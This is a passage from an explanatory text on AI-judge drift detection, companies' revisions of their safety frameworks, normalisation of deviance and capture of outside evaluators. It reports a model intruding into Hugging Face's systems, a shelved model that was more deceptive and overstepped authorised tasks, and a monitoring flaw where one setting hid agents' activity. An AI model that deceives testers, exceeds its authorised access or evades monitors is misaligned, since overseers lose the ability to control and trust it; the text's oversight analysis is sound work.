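Companies can compare an AI judge with other AI judges more cheaply than with people. Agreement between them is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The calculation used earlier for groups of human raters then gives

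10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more closely related, including those of judges from different companies. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge on a panel outperformed the panel's majority vote, because weaker judges that repeated one another's errors could outvote it.

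*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared how four AI judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, so a vote among them wouldn't have corrected the difference. But only one judge was clearly more permissive than the other clinician, so the gap partly reflects disagreement between the two clinicians.

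In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and named the broader risk "meta-evaluation drift". If one model scores another and a third model checks the scores, the models can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgement. A shared preference for fluency over accuracy could grow at each step without any of the models flagging it.

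Ulurmak and Kurban describe this as a risk but don't measure how often it happens. They propose comparing judges with human verdicts or with tasks that have known answers, since an extra AI judge would need checking too.

### Subtracting a frozen answer

In the earlier arithmetic, a rater's score was quality minus her standard. If the same judge scores a new answer and a frozen one in the same round, both scores contain the same standard:

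score of new answer = *q* − *s*

score of frozen answer = *f* − *s*

difference = *q* − *f*

Here *q* is the quality of the new answer, *f* is the quality of the frozen one, and *s* is the judge's current standard. The standard cancels, so nobody needs to know *s*. Because *f* never changes, any change in the difference is a change in the quality of new answers. Ansari and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the answer the same and changing the judge.

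In the example where quality rises by 1 each round until round 20 and then levels off, the rater's scores fall as if the work were getting worse. A frozen answer from round 0, with a quality of 50, removes this confusion.

| Round | Quality of new answer | Standard | Score of new answer | Score of frozen answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 51.25 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 3 |
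| 20 | 70 | 68 | 2 | −18 | 20 |
| 21 | 70 | 69 | 1 | −19 | 20 |
| 22 | 70 | 69.5 | 0.5 | −19.5 | 20 |

The new answers' scores drop from 2 to 0.5 after round 20, but the difference stays at 20, so the quality of new work has levelled off. The frozen answer's falling scores show how far the standard has moved. In the version where quality falls by 1 each round, the score never drops below −2, but the difference falls below −3 in the fourth round. A rule that halts a release below −3 would therefore work only if it used the difference.

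Real scores are noisy, so a single frozen answer isn't enough. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 anchor essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest would take about 100. If a school switched its judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average would seem to drop by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before. Recalibrating the new judge on 100 anchor essays removed almost all of this apparent drop.

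The subtraction fails if the judge's standard moves by different amounts for different answers. Gemma's new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If the frozen anchor items were weak and the new work strong, the difference would rise by 1.23 standard deviations even if the work had not improved. The anchor items therefore need to cover the same range of quality as the new work.

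Self-preference can cause a similar error. A new judge may favour text from its own model family, which may include the current AI system but not the system that wrote the anchors. In that case, the preference raises the scores of only the new answers, so the difference rises and the AI system seems to have improved.

### The "Who Drifted" method

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes an alarm that also reports whether the judge or the AI system has changed. It uses a set of anchors that people have already scored, and those human scores stay fixed. The judge first scores every anchor, and the average gap between its scores and the human scores becomes the baseline. After that, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new answers. Changes in the AI system's new answers can't affect these scores, so a lasting shift in them must come from the judge.

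The method gathers evidence by means of an imaginary bet that the judge has become stricter. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + *λ* × (baseline − gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, *λ*, may depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the judge has become stricter, gaps tend to fall below the baseline and the stake grows. A second bet, with the sign reversed, gains if the judge has become more lenient.

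The mathematician Jean Ville proved that in a fair game, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches *K* is at most 1/*K*, which limits how often luck alone can make the stake large. Because this limit covers the whole game, people can check the stake after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. In one of the tests, Li ran ten bets, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria. Li allowed a total false-alarm risk of 10 percent, or 1 percent for each bet, so each bet had to reach 100.

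Suppose the baseline is 0.5, *λ* is 1, and every rescored anchor has a gap of 0.4. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 new answers. Real gaps vary, so detection can take longer.

An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps to that rate only if it is run once. Over 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Li ran a common test after every new anchor score on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams. The betting method raised one in 3 percent.

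A separate alarm monitors the AI system's new answers. A cheap judge scores all of them, the main judge scores a sample, and the alarm goes off if quality on some topic seems to have fallen. The method combines the two alarms into a verdict, in which "system" refers to the AI system producing the answers.

| Alarm on new answers | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
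| Yes | Yes, earlier or within the waiting period | Judge |
| Yes | No, or only after the waiting period | System |

The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and the alarm on those answers may go off first.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on two collections that people had already scored, one of AI assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the change came after the first 300. In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most criteria slightly higher. With 200 anchors, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items on the assistants' answers.

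All 60 random streams used the same replacement, so they don't show that the method would detect 60 different updates. They also provide little evidence about whether it can tell the two causes apart, because the alarm on new answers responds only to falling quality, and a more lenient judge couldn't have set it off.

Li ran a better test by keeping the same model as judge but making it stricter, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method returned "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on the assistants' answers and wrongly returned "system" in the other 10. With a waiting period of 50 items, wrong verdicts rose to 29. On the summaries, where the strict instructions lowered scores more, there were no wrong verdicts with a waiting period of 300.

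In half of those 120 runs, the AI system's answers also got worse. Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict for these runs, because a company can't trust the alarm on new answers once its judge has changed. A company that receives this verdict should therefore recalibrate the judge and check the AI system again, since its answers may have gotten worse too.

With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change to the wrong side, which can be worse than missing it. In another test, Li artificially made the judge stricter and used only 50 anchors, with one rescoring for every 20 new items. The method then returned "system" in 48 of 60 runs on the assistants' answers, although only the judge had changed. A company that trusted this verdict might withdraw a good model. When only the AI system got worse, the method returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on the assistants' answers, but it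 missed the decline in 17, returning "none".

### What anchors can't settle

The baseline records how the judge scored on the first day, so the method detects later changes but not mistakes that were there from the start. A judge that has always preferred confident answers to accurate ones will show no drift. The human scores can reveal this fault, but only if someone checks the size of the gap between them and the judge's scores, as well as whether that gap has changed.

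Anchors can also stop resembling the work the judge now sees. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because users start asking for different things. Anchors made from short chat answers wouldn't reveal that a judge is poor at assessing long reports. Even anchors of the right kind can mislead. Gemma's new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors Zhang and Yang had selected, but by only 0.11 on a broader set of proposals, a difference that could be chance.

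A new judge may also have seen public anchors during training. Opus 4.6 gave a favourable rating to all 11 already decided conference papers it said it recognized, whereas Guo would have expected about 5. If a judge scores a familiar anchor more generously, the anchor's score rises while the scores of new answers don't. Keeping anchors private reduces this risk.

A company can replace old anchors with new ones, but the scorers' standards may have changed since the first set was scored. Swapping the sets would build that change into the baseline. It would be better to mix some old anchors in with the new ones and have people score both. If they score the old anchors lower than people did before, human standards have probably changed, though different raters could produce the same result.

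None of this shows whether a standard should have moved. Suppose a company tells its judge to demand a working link for every claim, as the raters did in the earlier example of invented citations. Anchors whose sources only looked plausible lose points, and the method correctly identifies the judge as the side that moved. The company then has to decide whether to restore the old judge or rescore the anchors. The frozen human scores can't guide that decision, because they came from the standard now in question.

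## How AI companies revise their own safety standards

When a new result conflicts with an old standard, whether that standard is a safety policy or an AI judge, an AI company has to decide which to trust. A company that relaxes a safety rule may have learned that the rule was mistaken, or it may have got used to a risk that once worried it. In 2025 and 2026, the leading companies relaxed some rules and tightened others.

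### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's written plan for preventing the worst harms its models could cause. It sets capability thresholds, each describing something dangerous a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The company tests how close a model is to each threshold. Once a model reaches one, the company must have the required safeguard in place, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

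Experience with a model can lead a company to change its safety threshold, its test or its interpretation of the result. Suppose a company promises to add a filter once a model can "substantially help" a beginner, and treats a score of 80 percent on a biology quiz as the warning sign. Its new model scores 85 percent. The company could rewrite the threshold as "help a beginner from start to finish", switch to a harder quiz, or decide that 85 percent doesn't amount to substantial help. Any of these could be right. Outsiders can see a rewritten threshold in the published policy, but they may never learn that the company reinterpreted a score.

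AI companies decide on their own safety standards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, other executives can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps govern the company.

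### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes, including these four.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stricter safeguards for a model that can copy itself and keep running unaided | More tests and faster preparation for such a model | This ability, at the level first chosen, doesn't call for stricter safeguards |
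| October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models that need the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | Security against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones under a state's influence | No need to stop sophisticated insiders or any under a state's influence | The dangers at this level depend little on insiders stealing a model |

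All four changes made the policy less demanding in some respect. The last changed the safeguard itself, in the same month that Anthropic first applied that level of safeguards to a model. Other revisions added requirements, such as a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The largest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

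Anthropic (2026) explained the change in its announcement of version 3.0. It said that thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

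Critics accepted parts of this explanation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new public risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments, though readers could easily think it had bound itself.

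### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its largest published revision in April 2025. Its original framework, from 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model rated above medium. The new version allows the release of models with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old limit applied to a model's rating after safeguards, so it also allowed the release of a high-risk model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium or below. But the remaining risk had to fit a defined category, whereas now the company's leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

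OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion, and a rating one level higher would have restricted their release. OpenAI said it would address the danger through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for misuse after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the revision more generally for covering only specific, named dangers that someone can measure.

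Dropping persuasion as a risk category just before it would have mattered looks suspicious, but persuasion is also hard to measure and may be easier to control after release than biological weapons. In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework and extended its safety reviews to some large deployments inside the company. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation among the four risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations.

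In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its practices after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered riskiest. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

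Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for hacking ability for the first time. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating had once sounded like a reason to stop, but by September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards. The company's framework already allowed this, and whether it was wise depends on how well the safeguards work.

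### Provisions about rivals

All three companies' standards let them take other developers into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

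Some commitments in Anthropic's 2026 policy depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary. But if even one competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

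The argument for such provisions is that one company's caution achieves little if another company's model already poses the same danger. For example, if a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, withholding a second model protects few people. The argument is weaker for dangers that each model adds separately, such as the risk that it might sabotage its own developer.

These provisions also link the companies' standards to one another. Suppose the safeguards of three companies rate 8, 7 and 4 on some scale. If the third releases a powerful model, a rule like OpenAI's would let the other two drop to 5 and still be more protective than their rival. Each could follow its written policy and point to the others to explain why its standard had fallen.

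### The normalisation of deviance

The best-known account of how an organisation gets used to a danger is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA and the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets kept flying with a joint they knew was faulty. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal one of these joints, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

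The design allowed for no damage to the rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and approved further flights. The damage came back, sometimes worse, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and each time the engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved had followed their procedures and hadn't knowingly gambled with lives. What would have alarmed a newcomer had come to seem normal to them.

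The shuttle's safe flights were weaker evidence of its safety than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle flight, and the previous 24 had all brought their crews home. By the rule of three from the earlier discussion of trust, 24 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 12 percent. Officials had also claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design had called for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

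An AI company could go through the same process. It might expect a model never to deceive its testers, find a few minor deceptions, release the model without visible harm, and treat a slightly higher rate as normal for the next one. Like the rater described earlier, whose standard drops along with the quality of the work, the company would never see a result that seemed bad enough to make it stop.

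The comparison has limits. NASA could inspect the rings after each flight and measure the damage, but a company may not find out what harm a model has done. The rings also stayed roughly the same from one flight to the next, while each AI model differs from the last. So past releases are even weaker evidence about the next one than past flights were.

### How to tell drift from learning

Some kinds of record would help to distinguish normalisation of deviance at an AI company from ordinary learning.

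| Evidence | Suggests normalisation | Suggests learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for relaxing a rule | Earlier models broke it and nothing bad happened | New findings about how the harm would occur |
| Timing | A model is about to break the rule | No model is close to it |
| Direction of changes | Rules that cost the company most get looser | Costly rules get tighter as well as looser |
| Old test results, judged again | Staff now accept what they once rejected and can't explain why | Staff can name the finding that changed their view |

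Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because a rule's faults often show only when a model gets close to it. Judging old results again, as with an anchor set, would give the most informative evidence. A company could take its test report on a model from 2025, remove the name and date, and ask the current safety team which safeguards the model needs. If the team demanded less than its predecessors had, it would have to explain why. The published frameworks and changelogs contain no such comparison.

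Anthropic's review of its first year provides some evidence of the more ordinary kind. On its policy updates page, the company listed four ways it had fallen short of its own requirements and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. One set of tests was three days late, and the new policy doubled the interval between tests. Tests in another area weren't designed to show a required safety margin, and the new policy dropped that specific margin. This matches the sequence Vaughan described, in which an organization misses a rule, finds no harm and then loosens the rule. But the lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. Its explanation that rushing makes tests worse is also plausible, so the case shows how drift could begin but doesn't establish that it did.

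The February 2026 rewrite doesn't fit Vaughan's account well. The engineers she studied believed they were upholding the same standard as before, whereas Anthropic announced that it was replacing its standard and cited competition as a reason. Outsiders can challenge an open decision like this. But it may also increase risk more than a hidden drift would, so the absence of normalisation of deviance doesn't show that a change was good.

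A drift could also begin when different people start reading the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company does replace such a team, people with different standards can end up applying the same written framework.

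### Two decisions in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

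This is evidence against the idea that a company will always find a way to read its tests favourably. OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and then promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release. This time, the rule it had tightened after that failure seems to have held.

A single decision can't show how the standard is moving. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and it was able to replace the model fairly soon, with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Test results for both models would let outsiders see whether the later one did better or OpenAI lowered its standard. On the day of the report about GPT-6.1, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, well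 before a release decision.

Anthropic's decision concerned its threshold for AI-accelerated research. One way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate. AI itself must also plausibly be a major cause of the speedup, and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

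Anthropic had struggled with this threshold all year. In February, it said that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as an extra precaution. In April, it clarified that the threshold meant doubling AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. In July, it decided that the threshold wouldn't apply if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing, for example because other sources of progress were declining. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

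The July revision made the threshold harder to reach in that situation. But in a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If it had instead declared that its models fell just short, the sequence would have looked much like normalisation. Before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the flight would fail. Anthropic's wording reverses that burden, because the company doesn't have to wait for proof that the acceleration has happened.

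A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic may have been responding to pressure, since the filing came five days after the outside evaluator METR published its own assessment of the company's acceleration. Declaring the threshold met also had milder consequences than it might have had before February, when Anthropic still had a general commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic's risk reports need outside review for models that meet the threshold, but development doesn't automatically stop.

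Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that, soon afterwards, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are better evidence of a working standard than the declaration alone because they slow the company's work.

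### Tests that models outgrow

Companies and researchers also have to replace tests because models get too good at them. When the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that strong models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer show which is stronger.

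Suppose a company's safety framework promises a filter once a model passes a biology test. If the company then replaces the test because models pass it, the promise no longer requires the filter, even though models have met the original condition. Replacing FrontierMath Tier 4 didn't relax any standard, since nobody had promised to do anything when a model reached a certain score.

By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing a written test doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a larger laboratory trial, which took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended, and the results were still ambiguous. Meanwhile, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so it wasn't using the search for a better test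 to avoid acting on the old results.

When an AI company replaces a safety test, running the old and new tests on the same models for a while would make the change easier to check. If the old test put a model above the threshold and the new one put it below, the company would have to explain why it trusted the new one.

### Limits that are designed to move

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

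The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 2.08. Lower values of either mean better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures the week before.

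Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that moves only after a developer has met a stated condition can still stop a developer that hasn't met it. But the proposal leaves out what would make the condition effective. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If each company judged its own safeguards, the limit could move whenever the company became more confident, even if its safeguards hadn't improved.

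Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it covers only the first stage of training and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies could also manipulate it easily, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

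OpenAI's own perplexity figures support part of this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. Mowshowitz still considered perplexity useful for tracking progress within one family of models. Comparing models from different companies is harder, partly because companies divide text into pieces differently.

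The models allowed under a limit on perplexity could therefore become more capable even if the limit never changed. Ivanov estimated this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a fixed perplexity, their general capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, models would improve roughly as much in two years under an unchanged limit as in one year without it. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models. The estimate could also be too low if, as Kaplan expects, a limit led companies to put more effort into later training.

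A perplexity limit that stays the same becomes a looser standard, because it allows more capability each year. To hold the allowed capability steady, regulators or companies would have to tighten the limit every year, and they would need other tests to know by how much.

### When the original rule was wrong

A company that fixes its rules in advance can write them before it has a finished model it wants to release, but it also knows less at that point. Anthropic's original rule for models that can copy themselves would have required expensive safeguards for an ability that, it later concluded, didn't call for them. Its three-month testing interval led to hurried tests. A company that promises security nobody can yet achieve is in effect promising to stop development, even if it doesn't intend to.

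A wrong rule can also be too lax. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring left out some training runs that used tools. If OpenAI had treated that arrangement as fixed, it would have kept a gap it knew about. A company therefore needs to be able to change its rules, but it is hard to stop it from using that power to excuse the model it is evaluating.

One solution is for a company to tighten its rules immediately but loosen them only after a delay. A looser rule would apply only to later models, so the model that prompted the change would still have to meet the old one. To use invented numbers, suppose a needless delay does 1 unit of harm, a mistaken loosening does 10, and waiting always reveals the mistake. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the loosening is a mistake exceeds 1 in 11. A real delay would reveal only some mistakes, so the chance would have to be higher.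 A company would also consider delay more harmful if it expected rivals to use the time to get ahead.

Publishing each change also helps somewhat. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish every revision and record what changed, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. But phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize" can stay in a policy for years while people gradually apply them less strictly. To detect this, the company would have to keep its old evidence and verdicts as well as its old rules, and let someone else judge the evidence again.

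## Outside evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

An outside evaluator judging an AI company's evidence can't do much unless the company gives it access to models, staff and records, and it will probably want to be invited back. This dependence could bias its judgement towards the company's interests or outlook, which is known as capture. A field experiment in India found serious bias of this sort among pollution auditors whom the polluters chose and paid. AI evaluators face some of the same pressures, but nobody has measured whether those pressures change their findings.

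### What capture means

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each company in an industry, so the companies organise and offer politicians votes and money. The rule costs each customer very little, so customers don't organise against it. Stigler tested this theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be higher in states where farms used many trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railways.

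In Stigler's account, officials can knowingly serve an industry without changing their minds. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak described regulators who sincerely come to share the industry's view. He suggested that they are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they know, see as part of their own group, or consider higher in status. A regulator who changes in this way has the blind spot that von Foerster described, because her new opinion feels to her like good judgement.

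Pressure on an AI evaluator can come through at least four channels.

| Channel | How it could affect a report |
|---|---|
| Money | A harsh report could cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Access | A harsh report could cost it the next invitation |
| Careers | Its staff may hope to work for the company |
| Shared outlook | Its staff may come to find the company's reasoning natural |

Access matters more in AI than in most industries, because outsiders can't buy or borrow an unreleased model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies largely control what evaluators assess, what they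 can publish and who pays.

A company that chooses its evaluator can also get a biased report without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose five honest evaluators would score a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and their scores typically differ from the true figure by 10 points in either direction. If the company can guess who will be most lenient and hires them, the published score will be about 12 points too low on average, or about 15 points too low with ten evaluators to choose from. This misleads the public as much as if capture had lowered the score by the same amount, though it isn't strictly capture.

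### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test new rules for two years on 233 plants randomly selected from a group of 473.

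Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and a central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers from independent agencies repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

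Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so they evidently knew how to take a correct reading. The experiment is strong evidence that letting plants choose and pay their auditors can corrupt what the auditors report, but it doesn't show that the auditors had come to believe their false figures. It also tested the reforms together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks or the central fund.

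Because a plant could hire a different auditor the next year, auditors had enough reason to report clean readings even without a contract that rewarded them. Most AI companies can replace their evaluators in the same way.

Back-checking is harder to copy than the rest of the reform. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a model's catastrophic risk is low. A second evaluator could repeat a specific test on the same version of a model, and could check whether a safety monitor catches what the first evaluator said it catches, but she would find it much harder to back-check an overall judgement about risk.

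### Rotation and job moves

If familiarity makes evaluators lenient, a company or regulator could replace them regularly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in suppliers' factories. Auditing teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, though this may be partly because factories had fixed some problems between visits. Teams also reported fewer when they had less experience or training, and when the supplier paid for the audit. The findings suggest that replacing evaluators regularly removes one cause of missed violations but may add another if the replacements have less experience or training.

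Evidence from financial auditing is mixed. In China, where the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after a fixed number of years, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to see her work. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied the same kind of rotation in the United States and found no sign that quality declined the longer partners stayed, and little benefit from bringing in a new partner. New partners' audits also took more hours.

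An AI evaluator who knows a company's systems well can find flaws that others would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the non-profit evaluator METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the agents' activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitoring mostly missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. When evaluators are rotated, each replacement has to learn the company's systems. If that takes four weeks, an evaluator who is replaced every three months would spend almost a third of her time learning, compared with 8 percent if she were replaced once a year. The paper suggests that where rotation isn't feasible, an embedded evaluator's colleagues who work elsewhere could periodically review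 her findings.

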